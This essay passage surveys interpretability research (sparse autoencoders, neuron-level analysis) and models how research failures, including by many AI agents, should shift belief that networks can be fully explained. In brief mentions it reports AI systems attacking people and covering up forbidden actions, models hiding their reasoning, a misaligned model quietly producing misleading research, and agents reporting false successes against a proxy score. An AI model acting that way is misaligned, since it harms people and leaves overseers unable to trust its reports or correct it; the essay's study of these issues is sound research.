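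#### Why researchers stopped studying single neurons

A neuron in a network produces one number for each input. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would represent one concept, but some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

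A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to do the untangling. It takes the list of activations x at one point in the original network and approximates it as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current input. The sum can have many thousands of terms, but training pushes nearly all of the strengths to zero. In a standard version, training minimises

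(size of the error)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where no strength is negative and a larger λ forces the autoencoder to use fewer patterns at once. The hope was that each pattern, or *latent*, would match one concept.

Early measurements of neurons seemed to justify the detour. Nick Cammarata recalls two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In an Anthropic study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

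#### The disappointing results of 2025

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts used tricks absent from the training data to get past a model's safeguards. The standard method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the network's activations.

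The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier that used a single autoencoder latent could not fit even the training examples. One with about 20 latents fitted them but did clearly worse on the new tricks. Extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used only the autoencoder's approximation, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded relevant information. The team cut back its basic research on the method and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

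Other groups reached similar conclusions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they were repeatedly misled by promising results, which disappeared when they looked hard for a better simple method to compare against.

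*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how a failed method can look successful. The researchers built artificial data whose true features they knew, then trained four leading autoencoder designs on it. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The true features of a real network are unknown, so someone studying one might have taken the 71% as a good sign.

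#### What the failures counted against

The DeepMind results started an argument about whether the method or the goal was at fault. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the linear probe, because a classifier that uses few concepts doesn't necessarily work better on new data. If so, the test showed little about sparse autoencoders. Marks also argued that when a method that doesn't use interpretability does a job better, people should mostly conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they thought. Poor reconstructions and blurred concepts, however, count against autoencoders in particular.

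Marks's distinction matters because most of the 2025 tests measured usefulness. A network could have a full explanation that helps nobody detect harmful prompts, so failure on that task is only indirect evidence about whether a full explanation is attainable. Smith and colleagues addressed that question more directly. They thought current autoencoders were far from finding a true set of concepts, and were unsure whether such a set exists. They also wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws in the method from fixable ones.

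Many people nevertheless became less hopeful about the whole goal. In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Robert Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda, one of the field's founding figures, thinks its most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

#### The challenge to the shared assumption

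Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that networks never needed untangling. Ordinary design faults made InceptionV1's last layer look incoherent, and weak tools made the problem worse. With later design improvements, and no change in the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

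Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately. Many of the jobs that seem unrelated to the main one are offshoots of it. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later in training also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what people count as one job.

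In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responded to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, and added the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The results were less encouraging about practical use. Neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

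These results undermine the assumption behind the autoencoders, but they are far from a full explanation. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Even someone who understood each neuron would still have to work out how the neurons work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs for each piece of text to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. A full explanation may therefore become much longer as models grow, even if every part of it is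 readable.

#### The calculation

Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.8 that a full explanation is attainable with another decade of work, and then sees ten projects that use sparse autoencoders fail. As in the running example, each family of methods has a 0.5 chance of being workable if a full explanation is attainable, and each attempt in a workable family has a 0.4 chance of success. All these numbers are illustrative.

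If the ten projects count as one family, because they all assume that people must untangle the neurons first, the credence falls to 0.67. Counting them as five families, perhaps because the autoencoders had different designs, lowers it to 0.37. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Credence, one family | Credence, five families |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.37 |
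| Each family workable with probability 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Each family workable with probability 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Attempts succeed with probability 0.2 in a workable family | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Attempts succeed with probability 0.8 in a workable family | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 5 failed projects | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 20 failed projects | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Initial credence 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Initial credence 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

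The initial credence has a large effect, but the failures don't help anyone choose it. The update depends most on the number of families of methods and the chance that each is workable. If there is only one family, it hardly matters whether five or twenty projects failed or how good they were. Counting one family is more plausible here, because better autoencoder designs don't help if there was nothing in the networks to untangle.

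Cammarata's argument bears on the chance that the family of methods is workable. It rests on direct study of neurons rather than on the autoencoders' failures, so using it does not count the same evidence twice. After the ten failures, someone it persuades to lower that chance from 0.5 to 0.2 should have a credence of 0.76 that the goal is achievable, only slightly lower than before the failures.

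The new results on neurons are also evidence that a full explanation is attainable. If they are twice as likely when it is attainable as when it isn't, they raise the credence from 0.67 back to 0.80. The factor of two is a guess, and the results aren't fully independent of one another. Cammarata is also a co-author of the main technical study from Goodfire, although the Anthropic study came from a different group.

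A full explanation might also need several methods at once, which the family formula doesn't allow for. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of Goodfire predicts that different parts of a network will need different tools. If some part could be explained only with sparse autoencoders, that family would have to be workable for the goal to be attainable. Ten failures would then lower the credence to 0.02. So before discounting a method's failures because other methods exist, people should ask whether those methods can replace it or only work alongside it.

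#### A change of priorities

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team was also moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less. Another is that the team has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

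These reasons make other work more valuable whether or not a full explanation is attainable, so the change is weaker evidence against the goal than a decisive failure would be. If two leading teams spend less time on a full explanation, another few years without one will also be less informative. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a related worry, that the uses of the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to foresee. A field that funds only work with a foreseeable use may never try the family of methods it needs.

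### Thousands of attempts by copies of one model

AI agents already do some of this research. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used agents to write descriptions of individual neurons in a language model. Using a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents suit this work because it consists of many similar tasks that can each be scored. But all of it belongs to one family of methods, the direct study of neurons. Describing more neurons adds depth within that family but will not show whether another approach would have worked better.

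Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 agents on an alignment problem and they all fail. If every agent used the same family of methods, the credence that the problem is solvable in the running example would be 0.67, the same as after ten attempts. If 990 agents used that family and the other ten each tried a different new one, the credence would be 0.18, and those ten agents would provide most of the evidence. A report that 1,000 agents failed is therefore of little use unless we know how many of them tried other families of methods.

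Even the ten families may be less varied than they look, because copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the model's habits keep it from pursuing any workable idea. If each family still has an even chance of being workable overall, the thousand failures leave the credence at 0.46 instead of 0.18. The failures could also share a cause if the model is misaligned and hides it, since every copy may then produce misleading research in the same way.

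Asking AI agents for originality may not help much. It made little difference when Nogueira and colleagues tested AI-written programs, though research agents have more room to explore than a short program allows. AI systems have also found new families of methods where people had been stuck for years, as with matrix multiplication. A laboratory that wants more varied attempts would do better to assign different assumptions to different agents, use models from several developers, and have someone outside the project sort the attempts into families before the results come in.

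Agents also need a reliable measure of success, and alignment has few. Smith and colleagues had already advised human researchers to spend much less time improving the usual measures of how accurately and sparsely an autoencoder reconstructs activations. A thousand agents could improve those measures far faster than people can. But in the artificial test of autoencoders, respectable reconstruction scores coincided with finding fewer than one in ten of the true features. Agents working towards such a score could therefore report many successes without making progress on the problem.
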